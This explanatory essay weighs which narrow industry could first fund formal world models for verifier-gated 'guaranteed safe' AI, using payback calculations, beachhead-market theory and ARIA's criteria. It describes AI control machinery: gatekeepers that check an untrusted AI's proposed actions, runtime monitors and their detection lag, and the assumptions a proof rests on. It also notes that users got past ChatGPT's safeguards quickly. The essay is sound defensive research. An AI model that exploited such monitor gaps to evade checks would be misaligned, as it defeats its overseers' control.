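# Choosing a first domain where a formal world model pays for itself

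## Formal world models and verifier-gated AI: why each waits for the other

A formal world model is a mathematical description of how some part of the world behaves, precise enough for a machine to reason from. Engineers write such models by hand for aircraft controllers, and epidemiologists use related models to simulate outbreaks. In the past few years, some AI researchers have wanted to use formal world models to constrain powerful AI systems, letting a system act only when a program has checked a proof that the consequences stay within agreed limits.

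Such a checkpoint needs a model of whatever the AI will act on, such as a power grid or a laboratory bench. Few of these models exist because the AI systems that would use them don't exist, and nobody builds those systems because the models are missing. One solution is to start in a narrow field where people would pay for the model even without those systems.

### Three parts and a water heater

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out and named the design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object to using testing as the main evidence of safety. They note that testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. Tests can reveal failures, but passing them doesn't show what a system will do on untested inputs.

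Their alternative has three parts. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI took a given action. The specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes or behaviours are acceptable. The verifier is a program that checks a proof, or a comparable certificate, that the system meets its specification relative to the world model.

A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose a controller heats a water tank that must never go above 80°C. The world model has three lines:

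- when the heater runs for a minute, the water warms by at most 2 degrees;
- when the heater is off, the water does not get warmer;
- the thermometer is never wrong by more than 1 degree.

The one-line specification requires that the water never exceed 80°C. Once a minute the controller reads the thermometer, runs the heater if the reading is 77°C or less, and otherwise leaves it off.

This controller meets the specification because water that starts at 80 or below stays there. Suppose the water is at 80 or below when a minute begins. If the thermometer reads 77 or less, the true temperature is at most 78, and a minute of heating brings it to at most 80. If the thermometer reads more than 77, the heater stays off and the water gets no warmer. Either way, the water is at 80 or below when the minute ends, so the same argument applies to every later minute.

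The verifier has to check that each step of this argument follows from the three lines of the model, but it does not have to find the argument, which is the hard part in real cases. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof checker can take only a few hundred lines of human-written code. So an untrusted AI can write the proof, and people need only trust the checker.

The model is also deliberately imprecise. It only bounds how fast the temperature can climb, without predicting the temperature itself. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses a similar temperature example to explain the "sound overapproximation" that the approach's proponents want, meaning a model that is correct but leaves a great deal unspecified. Such a model takes much less work to build than an exact one, but the verifier will reject some actions that would have been fine.

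Suppose an AI now controls the tank and has to heat the water as cheaply as it can. With the thermometer at 76, it proposes to run the heater for three minutes. The true temperature could be 77, so the water could reach 83, and the verifier rejects the plan. The simple rule above takes over as a backup. If the AI had proposed one minute, the water would have reached 79 at most, and the verifier would have accepted the plan. This is verifier-gated AI, an AI system whose actions are carried out only if a verifier accepts them. Nobody has to understand how the AI thinks. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis for a research programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), calls the gating system a "gatekeeper".

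The phrase "world model" also has a more popular meaning. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, describes the promise of giving an AI system an internal representation of its surroundings, which developers usually train from data. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026) identifies the distinctive question about these systems as whether the simulation matches physical reality closely enough to guide a real decision. Formal models face that question too, but they list their assumptions, so an engineer can measure whether the heater really adds no more than 2 degrees a minute. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. An opaque learned simulator is at level 1, and level 3 requires probabilistic models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited.

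### What the proof takes on trust

Suppose a technician replaces the heating element with a stronger one that adds 3 degrees a minute. The thermometer reads 77 when the water is at 78, the controller switches the heater on, and a minute later the tank is at 81. The proof is still valid, but only for a tank with the old element.

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to tell us anything about the real system. For the heater, that includes the three lines of the model, the choice of 80 as the right limit, the checker's code, the wiring that connects the controller to the element, and the assumption that the real tank matches the one in the model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the most detailed published criticism of the approach that its defenders have answered, illustrates this problem with the lander that took the Perseverance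 rover to the surface of Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the onboard software was free of certain faults. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only roughly 20% of the risk, so the proofs did not address the other 80%.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, they show that a system with a proof covering n steps will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the heater model has a one-in-a-million chance of error each minute, this lower bound is about 99.9% over a day (1,440 steps) and about 59% over a year. The real odds are probably much better, because the model can be wrong without the tank overheating. Still, the guarantee weakens over time if nobody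 checks the model against the tank.

The design therefore includes extra safeguards. A monitor checks incoming measurements against what the model allows and hands control to the backup when they don't match. The operator can also approve the AI for a limited period and require a new proof when that period ends. These safeguards add to the model owner's costs.

### The circle, premise by premise

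The argument that formal models and verifier-gated AI hold each other up goes like this:

1. A formal model of a real domain is expensive.
2. Its main prospective user is verifier-gated AI.
3. Nobody can build or test verifier-gated AI for a domain without a model of that domain.
4. So nobody has a reason to pay for the model first.

If all of these premises were right, the field would be stuck, and the third is the strongest. Without a world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues explain, a verifier can only check relations between a system's inputs and outputs, and harm usually comes from the later effects of those outputs. One exception they give is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust, where the "world" consists only of constraints on the program's inputs and some assumptions about what an attacker can do. Researchers can also develop the gating machinery on invented domains; Dalrymple's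 thesis planned to show a certified controller in simulation first. They may even be able to do without a separate world model by extracting a readable decision rule from the AI and proving things about the rule directly. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open whether that would be easier, but they observe that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. For an AI that acts on the physical world, researchers therefore need a model before they can test the gate.

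The first premise is true today but getting weaker. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the systems for which we now have formally verified properties are simpler than the ones the approach needs to reach, and that building them is "currently very labour intensive". Dickson thinks the gap is enormous. He writes that in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially minimal one, while proving that a given virus is harmless would require simulating whole human bodies over years. That overstates the work required, because it assumes an exact model where a sound bound might be enough. But finding a bound that is both true and tight enough to be useful takes skilled work.

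The defenders expect AI assistants to help with that work by drafting pieces of a model, suggesting edits and producing surprising counterexamples, much as coding assistants already help programmers. They point to WorldCoder, a system in which a language model writes a program describing its environment. Dickson replies that there is good evidence that AI helps with proving, but little that it helps with modelling and specification, where he thinks most of the difficulty lies. Since then, evidence of AI's programming ability has grown. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working alone, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

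This matters because a formal model is also a long piece of exact text. But someone rebuilding an existing program can run the old and new versions side by side, while someone modelling a heater has to measure the heater. Dalrymple's thesis also requires teams of humans to audit the models, since the whole guarantee depends on them. So cheap AI labour should reduce the cost of writing a model much faster than the cost of finding out whether it is true.

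A well-chosen starting point can make the second premise false, and it is already false for some models. Engineers modelled aircraft controllers without waiting for verifier-gated AI. The defenders list passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles among the current or near-future uses of the approach. Dalrymple and colleagues add smaller tasks that they think would be worth money soon and need no elaborate model, such as a computer that provably refuses a login without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. One investment may also serve several buyers. *Gaia Network*, a proposal for reaching a related AI safety design in small commercial steps, gives the example of nutritional data that food companies, logistics firms and public health agencies could all buy.

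Dickson argues that formal world models are missing because they are infeasible, and that the lack of a customer does not explain their absence. A proof that a drone cannot hurt anyone would be hugely valuable even if AI had never come along, so he reasons that we could all name several such proofs if they were remotely practical, and we cannot.

I see no way to dismiss this in general, and it would be a mistake to ignore it when choosing a starting domain.

 

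His argument is strongest against broad promises about physical outcomes, which are his target. It is weaker against narrower proofs, and he accepts that verified software was worth having on the way to Mars. An empty market can also mean that the price was too high, and at least the programming and proving are getting cheaper. But where people have wanted a guarantee for decades and never got one, lack of demand is probably not the obstacle, and a project that starts there is likely to fail for the same reasons as before. Fields where somebody has already paid for formal work are a safer place to look for a first domain.

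Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion also assumes that whoever pays collects the benefit. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the costs of their approach to spread out over time, because once good specifications and verification methods exist, checking the next AI system against them should be far cheaper. Society would benefit from this, but the first investor bears the whole cost of a model that later arrivals may reuse. A government might therefore reasonably go first, while a company would rather wait for someone else to do so.

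### Three ways out

Public subsidy is the most direct way to break this deadlock. A state agency or a charity pays for the model and does not ask for its money back. But this removes a useful signal of whether the model is good enough, because a free model can sit unused for years before anyone admits that it isn't.

A funder can instead start by building general tools, such as a modelling language, a proof checker and AI assistants, hoping to make every later model cheaper. This addresses the first premise and postpones the choice of domain.

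The remaining option is to start in a first domain, a narrow field that business writers call a beachhead. The model must be worth paying for to people who want it for their own reasons, such as finding faults sooner or running equipment closer to its limits. They would still have a useful model if verifier-gated AI never arrived, and if it did arrive, the model would already be paid for and tested in use. Dalrymple's earlier and much larger plan, the Open Agency Architecture, lacked this advantage, because it is hard to imagine who would buy a small part of what it proposed. The plan called for a detailed simulation of the world, and *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of the plan that goes by his online name, compares the result to an international organisation.

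These routes combine easily, and the original ARIA thesis did so by proposing that public money pay for shared tools and for teams working on specific applications. Dalrymple wanted the programme to end with a demonstration "in at least one narrow domain" that AI decision tools or controllers could beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. He suggested electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks as candidates. ARIA (2025) later described stopping the programme's machine-learning strand, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now emphasises tools and cybersecurity.

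The thesis also required that full deployment in the chosen field be worth billions of pounds by the programme's estimate. That figure counts what the AI would earn once it was running behind its gate. A field could therefore meet the requirement easily and still offer nothing to the people who paid for the model until the AI worked, so the model and the AI would still each depend on the other.

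## What it means for a formal model to pay for itself

A formal model pays for itself if its standalone value exceeds the cost of building and maintaining it, and if its users end up better off than they would have been with the baseline, the best alternative open to them. Standalone value is the total benefit to the model's users over its working life, counted as if verifier-gated AI never arrived. It excludes that AI's benefits because a first domain has to repay the people who fund its model before any such AI is in use.

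The baseline for a formal model's savings is what an ordinary model would save. A company that has never had a computer model of its operations may save a great deal from its first one, whether or not it is formal. Electricity markets, for instance, already save money with optimisation models that come without proofs. If a formal model brought the same savings, they would not be a reason to choose it over an ordinary model.

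### A model, a formal model and a proof

The owner of a water tank that must never go above 80°C could be paying for three different things.

Even a rough model, such as a spreadsheet, lets her predict how fast the water will warm and cool, so she can heat it when electricity is cheap. The spreadsheet only has to be about right on an ordinary day, and no machine has to reason from it.

Writing a model formally has some value before anyone proves anything. To write down that the thermometer is never wrong by more than 1 degree, somebody has to look up its tolerance, and may find that the manual and the installer disagree. A program can search the model for sequences of events that end above 80 degrees, and engineers can try those sequences on the real tank. When a technician fits a stronger heating element, the owner can see which line of the model to change.

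A proof covers every case the model allows. A simulator could run ten thousand random days without combining a thermometer that reads a degree low with an element at full strength. An owner who had only those runs would sensibly leave a margin and stop heating at 70°C instead of 77°C. With a proof, she can use those 7 degrees and perhaps skip some testing. The owner can therefore make money from a proof even if no accident was going to happen.

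An ordinary simulator often supplies the predictions for much less money, and a careful engineer can get part of the benefit of writing a formal model by reviewing the documents and testing more thoroughly. The case for a candidate domain therefore depends on what formality and proofs add to simulation, document review and testing.

### The payback calculation

The simplest measure is the number of years before a model has earned back its cost:

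payback time = build cost ÷ (yearly benefit − yearly upkeep)

Here is an example with invented figures. A formal model of a company's water-treatment works would cost £6m to build and £0.5m a year to keep up to date. It would be worth £1.2m a year through better operation and £0.8m a year through avoided accidents. After upkeep, the company would gain £1.5m a year, so the model would pay back its build cost in 4 years.

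But suppose an ordinary simulator costs £2m, needs £0.2m a year in upkeep, and already brings the full £1.2m from better operation. The extra £4m for the formal model then buys £0.8m a year in avoided accidents, less £0.3m in extra upkeep. That leaves £0.5m a year, so the extra money takes 8 years to come back.

This simple formula treats a pound in year 8 as equal to a pound today. A company that could have earned a return elsewhere will discount later money. If C is the build cost, B the yearly benefit, U the upkeep and r the discount rate, the net gain over T years is

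gain = (B − U)/(1 + r) + (B − U)/(1 + r)² + … + (B − U)/(1 + r)ᵀ − C

The discounted payback time is the T at which this gain reaches zero:

T = −ln(1 − rC/(B − U)) ÷ ln(1 + r)

At a discount rate of 10%, the invented case looks like this:

| | Ordinary simulator | Formal model with proofs | Extra for formality and proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build cost | £2m | £6m | £4m |
| Yearly upkeep | £0.2m | £0.5m | £0.3m |
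| Yearly benefit | £1.2m | £2.0m | £0.8m |
| Yearly surplus | £1.0m | £1.5m | £0.5m |
| Simple payback | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| Discounted payback | 2.3 years | 5.4 years | 16.9 years |
| Net gain over 10 years | £4.1m | £3.2m | −£0.9m |

If the company plans to rebuild the plant in ten years, the formal model makes a profit of £3.2m, but the simulator is the better purchase because it makes £4.1m. At a discount rate of 12.5% or more, the company never recovers the extra £4m, however long the plant runs, because the yearly surplus of £0.5m is no more than the £4m would have earned elsewhere.

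The result is worse if the company already owns the simulator. It can't recover the £2m it spent, so a formal replacement costs the full £6m and still adds only £0.5m a year. The simple payback is 12 years, and discounted at 10% the investment never pays back. The modellers can reduce the cost by reusing the measurements taken for the simulator, which may be the most expensive part of the work.

The accident figure is the least reliable. A saving of £0.8m a year could mean that the proofs prevent an £8m accident with a one-in-ten chance of happening each year. If half of these accidents start outside the model, say with a contractor who connects a valve backwards, the benefit falls to £0.4m, the surplus falls to £0.1m, and the payback time rises to 40 years. If the proofs address only a fifth of the risk, as in the Mars landing example, they save £0.16m a year, which doesn't cover the extra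 upkeep.

It also takes a long time to correct a bad estimate from experience. A plant with a one-in-ten yearly risk of an accident has a 59% chance of getting through five years without one, even if nobody has proved anything about the plant. A buyer who wants evidence sooner has to look at results that appear more quickly, such as the faults that modellers find in existing procedures, or how much closer to its limits the plant can safely run.

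### Income that doesn't count

A grant changes who pays for a model, but not how much the model is worth to its users. In August 2024, Dalrymple's programme invited applications from teams that wanted to use its methods in real industries. It offered £5.4m to about ten teams for pilot projects and planned about £8m more for two to four full-time teams. ARIA was willing to fund prospective customers as well as product developers, so that the customers could supply data and explain what they needed. This is a reasonable way to learn about an industry, but customers who take part with ARIA's funding have not yet shown that they would pay for a model themselves.

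Aulet (2024), who teaches entrepreneurship at MIT, tells founders to show proof that someone is paying for the product and not to rely on anecdotes. A good test for a formal model is whether the operator pays for upkeep out of its own budget after the grant ends. If it does, the model is probably worth at least the cost of that upkeep to the operator.

Prestige is a weaker substitute. A company may sponsor a verified demonstration because it looks good at a conference, but it has little reason to pay for a second one or to care whether the model stays accurate. (A reputation for reliability that wins customers is different and belongs among the benefits.)

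Value that depends on future AI is harder to exclude because it may be real. In the ten-year case, formality lost £0.9m. If there were a 10% chance that verifier-gated AI would arrive in ten years and make the model worth another £25m, that chance would be worth £0.96m today, discounted at 10%, which is just enough to turn the loss into a gain. But nobody can check either the 10% or the £25m, and slightly more optimistic guesses would make almost any project appear worthwhile. A funder who cares about AI safety can include this sum in her own decision, but it doesn't belong in the standalone value, because the point of a first domain is that its users don't have to share her forecast.

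### When somebody else gets the benefit

So far the example has assumed that the water company pays for its own accidents. Suppose instead that spills harm a town downstream and the company doesn't pay for the damage. The company would then spend the extra £4m, plus £0.3m a year in extra upkeep, and get nothing back. The formal model is worth as much as before, but the town gets the benefit.

A law that makes the company liable would put the cost of an accident back on the people who can prevent it, and an insurer could do something similar through its premiums. Some industries need no such arrangement. Intel, for example, had to pay for its own mistake when it replaced flawed Pentium processors in the 1990s.

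The government can also pay on the town's behalf. Unlike a research grant, this payment is justified by the harm avoided, which officials can estimate. Governments may also discount future benefits less than companies do. At a discount rate of 3.5%, the extra £4m takes about nine and a half years to recover, compared with nearly 17 at the company's 10%.

Many firms may each gain a little from the same model. Suppose ten companies run treatment works similar enough to share one, and each could avoid £0.2m a year in accident costs. For the same extra £4m, plus £0.3m a year in upkeep, together they would save £2m a year and recover the £4m in under two and a half years. No company would build the model alone, because its own £0.2m saving is less than the upkeep, and each would prefer that the other nine pay for a shared one.

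A trade association could collect the money in advance, or a software company could build the model and sell licences. Dalrymple's programme allowed for licensing, since teams would own the models they built. ARIA asked only for a non-commercial licence to use their data in the programme's research. Ownership helps the first builder recover the cost, but it also lets that builder withhold the model from people who could reuse it.

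### The theory of starting small

Geoffrey Moore's 1991 book *Crossing the Chasm* is about how a new product finds its first serious customers when most buyers would rather let others try it first. Visionaries will buy an unproven technology because they like where it is heading, but many products fail before they win over the much larger group Moore calls pragmatists. According to Lenny's Newsletter's *Geoffrey Moore on finding your beachhead, crossing the chasm*, pragmatists buy only if the product solves a pressing problem of theirs and they trust it to work.

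According to *Quaking Up with Geoffrey Moore* in strategy+business, Moore advises sellers to find one industry where a broken, mission-critical process causes managers enough trouble that they will risk trying something new. The seller should give those managers a complete solution, dominate that niche, and only then move to a neighbouring one where buyers will recognise the first customers' names. One of his clients, Lawson Software, had been selling accounting software to anyone who would buy it, and its sales had stalled at around $40m a year. On Moore's advice, it concentrated on health care. By about 2000, its revenue was around $300m, more than a third of it from health care.

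Aulet, too, uses the military word "beachhead". In *What is a Beachhead Market*, a 2013 lecture at MIT, he recommends that a young company put all of its limited money and time into one market. It should be the easiest market to capture, provided it is large enough to bring in more cash than the company spends, and he expects that it usually won't be the biggest. In O'Reilly's *Select a Beachhead Market*, an extract from Aulet's book, he warns that first-time founders find it painful to ignore other markets and often try to hedge their bets.

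Researchers who study information infrastructure, such as the Internet, reached a similar rule. A network is worth little to its first users if its value depends on people who will join later. Hanseth and Lyytinen (2010), in *Design Theory for Dynamic Complexity in Information Infrastructures*, call this the bootstrap problem. They recommend making the early version simple and directly useful to its first users, and keeping the design modular so that it can grow in unplanned ways. They had also proposed the rule of immediate usefulness in *Theorizing about the Design of Information Infrastructures* (2004), drawing on the Internet and on health-care systems in Norway. There they also advised designers to build on what users already have installed.

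This advice makes sense for formal models, at least with the first customer. The modeller should pick one operator with one expensive problem, work with the operator's existing data and software, and model only as much of the plant as that problem requires. Lenny's Newsletter reports that Moore thinks discounts are ineffective at this stage because they don't reduce the buyer's risk. Subsidising a model has the same weakness, since an operator who gets it for free still suffers if it is wrong.

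The analogy fails at the second customer. A company can adapt hospital accounting software for shops, but a model of a processor is no use to a power grid operator. O'Reilly's *Glossary*, also taken from Aulet's book, describes a follow-on market as either neighbouring buyers of the same application or another application for the same customer. Moving from chips to power grids fits neither description.

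Moore defines a single market even more strictly. Taussig (2011), in *Why Geoffrey Moore believed in monolithic markets*, quotes his requirement that customers "reference each other when making a buying decision". In Moore's example, a doctor in Boston and a doctor in Zaire buy the same heart monitor for the same purpose. If they can't talk to each other, they belong to different markets, because the first sale doesn't help the seller make the second. A chip designer and a grid engineer have even less in common, since the doctors at least wanted the same machine. Taussig, a venture capitalist, has seen companies spend all their money on plans to add up many small adjacent markets, each of which turned out to need a new investment. Founders also tend to assume that buyers will spread the word about a good product, which a16z's *‘Crossing the Chasm’, in Practice* describes as a mistake.

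Savings in the first domain don't automatically fund the next one either. Aulet's start-up uses the cash from its beachhead market to enter the next. A chipmaker that saves millions with a formal model has no reason to spend them on modelling the grid. A toolmaker that sells to both industries might pay for that, and so might a public funder, but then the plan depends on tools and skills being reusable, which success in the first domain doesn't establish.

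The infrastructure theory fits the modelling tools better than it fits the models. Each person who joins a network can make it more useful to the others, but a water company gains nothing just because an airline also has a formal model. Starting is easier because the water company doesn't have to wait for the airline, though growth won't be self-reinforcing. A shared modelling language is more like a network, since every new user may add to its libraries and to the supply of people who can write in it.

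All of this advice also rests on selected cases. Moore told strategy+business that when people ask whether he has checked his facts, he always says no, "because there are no facts". Lawson did well, but it was one client, and Moore sat on its board. The Internet succeeded, so its history can't show how many other networks followed the same rules and failed.

### The commercial criteria in ARIA's 2024 call

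The 2024 call for applications to Dalrymple's programme lists seven criteria, (a) to (g), that a field suitable for an early demonstration would probably meet. Some concern whether anyone can model the field, and one concerns biased data. The commercial criteria are the need for high trust (d), large-scale relevance (f) and an existing baseline (g).

ARIA wanted this part of the programme to counter the view that guaranteed safe AI has no more economic value than ordinary AI. This is the same comparison as the one between the simulator and the formal model, except that both options now use AI. A sceptic could accept that AI will run water plants more cheaply and still doubt that the guarantee adds anything. To answer that doubt, ARIA would have to show that a guarantee lets operators use AI where they otherwise wouldn't, or get more value from it where they already use it.

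A win here would not establish standalone value, because a guaranteed AI controller could beat an ordinary one in a field where the formal model was worthless before the controller arrived. Conversely, a formal model could pay for itself by helping human engineers find faults in a field where ordinary AI turned out to be reliable enough without it.

Criterion (f) keeps the founding thesis's requirement that full deployment be worth billions of pounds. This makes sense for a public agency with £59m to spend on the programme, because a success in a tiny field might persuade nobody. But the requirement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to pay for itself. The invented water company had a 4-year payback on a benefit of £2m a year, while a field worth £5 billion may contain no single buyer who would recover £6m, for instance because most of the benefit goes to the public. O'Reilly's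 *Estimate the Total Addressable Market (TAM) for the Beachhead Market*, from Aulet's workbook, even treats a market that is too big as a danger. For a first domain, (f) would be better if it measured how much one identifiable buyer would gain each year from the model alone.

Under the call, a large prize was not enough, and ARIA would judge the pilots partly on whether they understood their customers and had a credible path to deployment. A later call from Dalrymple's programme, on using formal methods for cyber defence, similarly requires applicants to show an interest in large-scale deployment and an ability to carry their work towards it, for example through spin-off companies or partnerships.

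Criterion (g) is the most useful of the three. It requires that people already handle the problem somehow, even if their methods are rough or expensive, so that anyone can numerically compare a new model or controller with current practice. Without that comparison, nobody can calculate the yearly benefit in the payback formula. The programme also expected customers to help measure how well their existing operations worked.

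But a comparison with current practice alone can mislead. If a team replaces a ten-year-old scheduling procedure with a formal model, a modern optimiser and fresh data, and costs fall by 5%, the optimiser and the data may account for the whole saving. A fair trial would add an ordinary simulator that used the same optimiser and data. Only the difference in results between that simulator and the formal model could be credited to formality. A strong baseline also makes the purchase harder to justify, as the water company found when it already owned a simulator. A formal model is easier to sell in a field with no existing model, but much of the credit there will belong to having any model at all.

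Existing AI tools can cut the cost of writing a formal model, and the calculation should include that saving. But they also make ordinary simulators, the baseline, cheaper and better. If AI halved both build costs in the invented example, the extra cost of formality would drop to £2m and the simple payback time would fall from 8 years to 4. If AI-written tests also let the simulator prevent £0.3m of the accidents, formality would add only £0.2m a year after upkeep, and the payback time would be 10 years, longer than without AI.

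### Do the fields that most need trust adopt too slowly?

Criterion (d) is that AI faces serious barriers in the field because it is unreliable and mistakes would be dangerous or very costly. The reasoning is that a guarantee is worth most where people won't act without one. A proof would add little to a film recommendation service, but a hospital might refuse to switch on a controller that lacks one.

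The literature on starting small gives reasons to worry about this choice. University of Oslo's *Complexity theory and bootstrapping*, a set of teaching slides on infrastructure design, recommends beginning with simple, non-critical practices and motivated users. MIT Sloan Executive Education's *Launching a successful start-up #3* describes a similar approach by one of Aulet's students, Pedro Valencia, who had patented a way to make nanoparticles for medicine, including a polymer that sticks to the skin and releases a drug slowly over 24 hours. After weeks of talking to hospitals and cancer centres, his team chose sunscreen, partly because it needed less time and money than medical markets overseen by the US drug regulator, even though the medical need was greater. They began with triathletes in their thirties.

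Moore gives the opposite advice, telling companies to look for a mission-critical process that has broken. Lawson sold back-office software to hospitals, which were slow buyers with complicated internal politics. That was part of their appeal, because the largest supplier of such software had put its effort elsewhere. The two cases are compatible, because Lawson entered a safety-critical industry through its accounts, where errors don't kill patients.

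Over ten years of use, the invented formal model gained £3.2m at a discount rate of 10%. If a regulator takes three years to approve the model and the company has to keep it up to date in the meantime, that gain becomes a loss of about £0.3m, even with a full ten years of use afterwards. In a field where approval takes that long, the guarantee has to be worth considerably more for the model to break even. Dalrymple's programme had a tight schedule by this standard. It planned to choose its later projects in early 2026 and hoped to have an operator using the result in a critical field by 2028.

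Criterion (d) also assumes that unreliability is the main obstacle, which is probably true in some fields. In others, an operator may hesitate for reasons that a proof about the plant doesn't address, such as a law requiring a human signature or unsettled liability for software errors.

Still, the delay applies mainly to models that act on their own. A model that controls pumps may need approval, but one that engineers consult before changing the settings usually needs much less, because the engineers still make the decision. The 2024 call covered both kinds, decision-support tools and autonomous controllers. An operator can also use a formal model from the first day to look for faults in existing procedures. But a company can't cut its testing or safety margins until whoever enforces them accepts the proof as a substitute, so a buyer should leave that benefit out of the calculation until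 this has been agreed.

So the first domain should be one where mistakes are expensive, as in (d), but also one where the buyer can start using the model without anyone else's approval. In the water example, the test is whether the engineers would gain enough just from checking their own plans with the model to cover its cost.

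## Which domains can be modelled well enough

A first domain has to be one where modellers can keep the model's errors from making the proved conclusions false. Every model has errors, and many are still useful, but a water company whose engineers check their plans against a formal model gains nothing if the model is wrong about the pipes.

### What a proof needs from its model

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses a bouncing ball to show how much a proof depends on its assumptions. The seemingly obvious claim that a ball will never bounce higher than its starting height is false if the ball is thrown upwards at the start. Platzer can prove the claim only after adding assumptions, such as that the ball starts at rest and that gravity pulls it down.

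Proofs about water tanks and trains depend on assumptions in the same way. Modellers can write these assumptions down for others to check, make the model loose enough that reality is unlikely to fall outside it, and watch the running system for signs that the model no longer fits.

Loosening a model means allowing for several possibilities where only one will happen. An engineer could work out exactly when a car speeds up or slows down from its gear, engine speed and distance to the next car. Platzer suggests it may be better to assume only that the car either accelerates or brakes, and to prove that both are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people similarly, with a model that lists a set of things each person might do and a verifier that has to check every one.

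The water tank, with its limit of 80°C and a thermometer accurate to within 1 degree, shows how much usefulness a looser model costs. If the model says that the heater adds at most b degrees a minute, the verifier can accept a run of k minutes from a reading of r only if

r + 1 + kb ≤ 80

Suppose the engineers have measured 100 tanks of the same make. With invented measurements, their choice of b looks like this:

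| Assumed maximum heating per minute | Tanks for which it is true | Longest run allowed from a reading of 60°C | Highest reading at which a one-minute run is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 degrees | 60 | 10 minutes | 77.2°C |
| 2 degrees | 97 | 9 minutes | 77°C |
| 3 degrees | 100 | 6 minutes | 76°C |
| 6 degrees | 100 | 3 minutes | 73°C |
| 20 degrees | 100 | none | 59°C |

With the model loosened from 2 degrees to 3, the owner loses one degree of working temperature and a third of the longest run, but the model becomes true of the three unusual tanks. It would also have covered the stronger heating element in the earlier example. Loosening it further gains nothing for these tanks. At 20 degrees the model is still true, but the verifier blocks any heating of water that is already at 60.

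A domain can be modelled well enough if someone can find a bound that is loose enough to be true but tight enough to leave useful things to do.

Checks at run time can catch some of the cases where the bound is false. Platzer and a colleague developed ModelPlex, a method that derives a formula from the model, which a computer then evaluates as the system runs. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), the system is safe as long as the formula holds for the current measurements and control choices. Engineers can make a similar comparison before they deploy a system. In *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), validation means checking by experiment that the conditions assumed in the proof hold, within tolerances chosen for the purpose.

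How quickly a monitor detects a problem depends on how accurate its sensors are. With the old element, the water warms by at most 2 degrees a minute, but each reading can be wrong by 1 degree in either direction, so the reading could rise by 4 degrees in a minute without contradicting the model. Suppose the new element adds 3 degrees a minute. After n minutes of continuous heating, the reading will have risen by at least 3n − 2 degrees, while the model allows at most 2n + 2, so the monitor is certain to detect the problem after five minutes. That is soon enough if the tank starts cold, but if the water is already at 75°C when the technician finishes, it can reach 81°C in two minutes without any alarm.

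Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of the approach, maintained a software-testing tool used by about a million developers. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he calls run-time monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That is true of an unconditional guarantee, but if the guarantee depends on certain conditions, monitoring is still useful for checking that they hold.

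### ARIA's four technical criteria

The 2024 call from Dalrymple's programme includes four criteria that concern the modelling itself: (a), (b), (c) and (e).

Under (a), a field should offer a series of problems of the same type, from simple to complex. Parcel delivery meets this test because a team can start with one van and five addresses and work up to fifty vans. Each step shows how fast the work grows. A plant with 10 on-off valves has 1,024 combinations of settings, and one with 30 has more than a billion, so a verifier that tries every combination will soon fail. A team that starts small finds this out with little effort, and can then look for a way to split the plant into parts and prove things about each part separately. ARIA wanted its pilot teams to write such a series of problems by hand, before the programme's AI tools were ready.

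Predicting whether a new virus will make someone ill fails this criterion. A model of one cell isn't a small version of a model of a patient, because illness also depends on the immune system and on how organs affect each other. Successfully modelling a cell would therefore be little evidence that we could model a patient.

Criterion (b) rules out fields where the main difficulty is unsolved science. The call gives two warning signs, which are that scientists disagree about important parts of the model or that nobody can measure the phenomenon in enough detail. ARIA prefers problems where "there's just a lot of moving parts". Water networks pass because engineers understand flow and pressure in a pipe, and the difficulty is that a city has thousands of pipes.

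Biologists cannot yet model the effect of arbitrary DNA on the human body well enough to verify that it is safe. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that about 40 percent of the RNA in humans is unknown. He estimates, with some exaggeration, that building a machine that could verify that any DNA is safe would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

People disagree about how deeply a domain must be understood before it can be modelled well enough. In the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who wrote a proposal with Max Tegmark for provably safe systems, argues that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience. Another commenter replies that engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, mostly taken from measurements, and that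 someone who knew only the fundamental theory would have no idea how water freezes under pressure.

For choosing a domain, it matters more that a model has been tested than that it follows from fundamental physics. A water company needs a model of its pumps that engineers have tested on pumps, with a known range of error, even if nobody can derive it from particle physics. Ammann, who wrote the reply to the critics, gives the example of a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its developers simulated the bat's soft rubber as three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. But nobody had proved a limit on the error, so the model would still need more work before a verifier could use it.

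Criterion (c) excludes fields where small differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. Suppose that errors in a weather model double every two days. A forecaster who starts with an error of 0.1 degrees and can tolerate 3.2 can forecast ten days ahead, because the error reaches 3.2 after five doublings. Sensors ten times more accurate would add less than a week. To forecast 30 days ahead, she would need sensors about a thousand times more accurate than the ones she has. She could instead let the model allow a wider range of temperatures, but that range would soon include every temperature ever recorded in the town.

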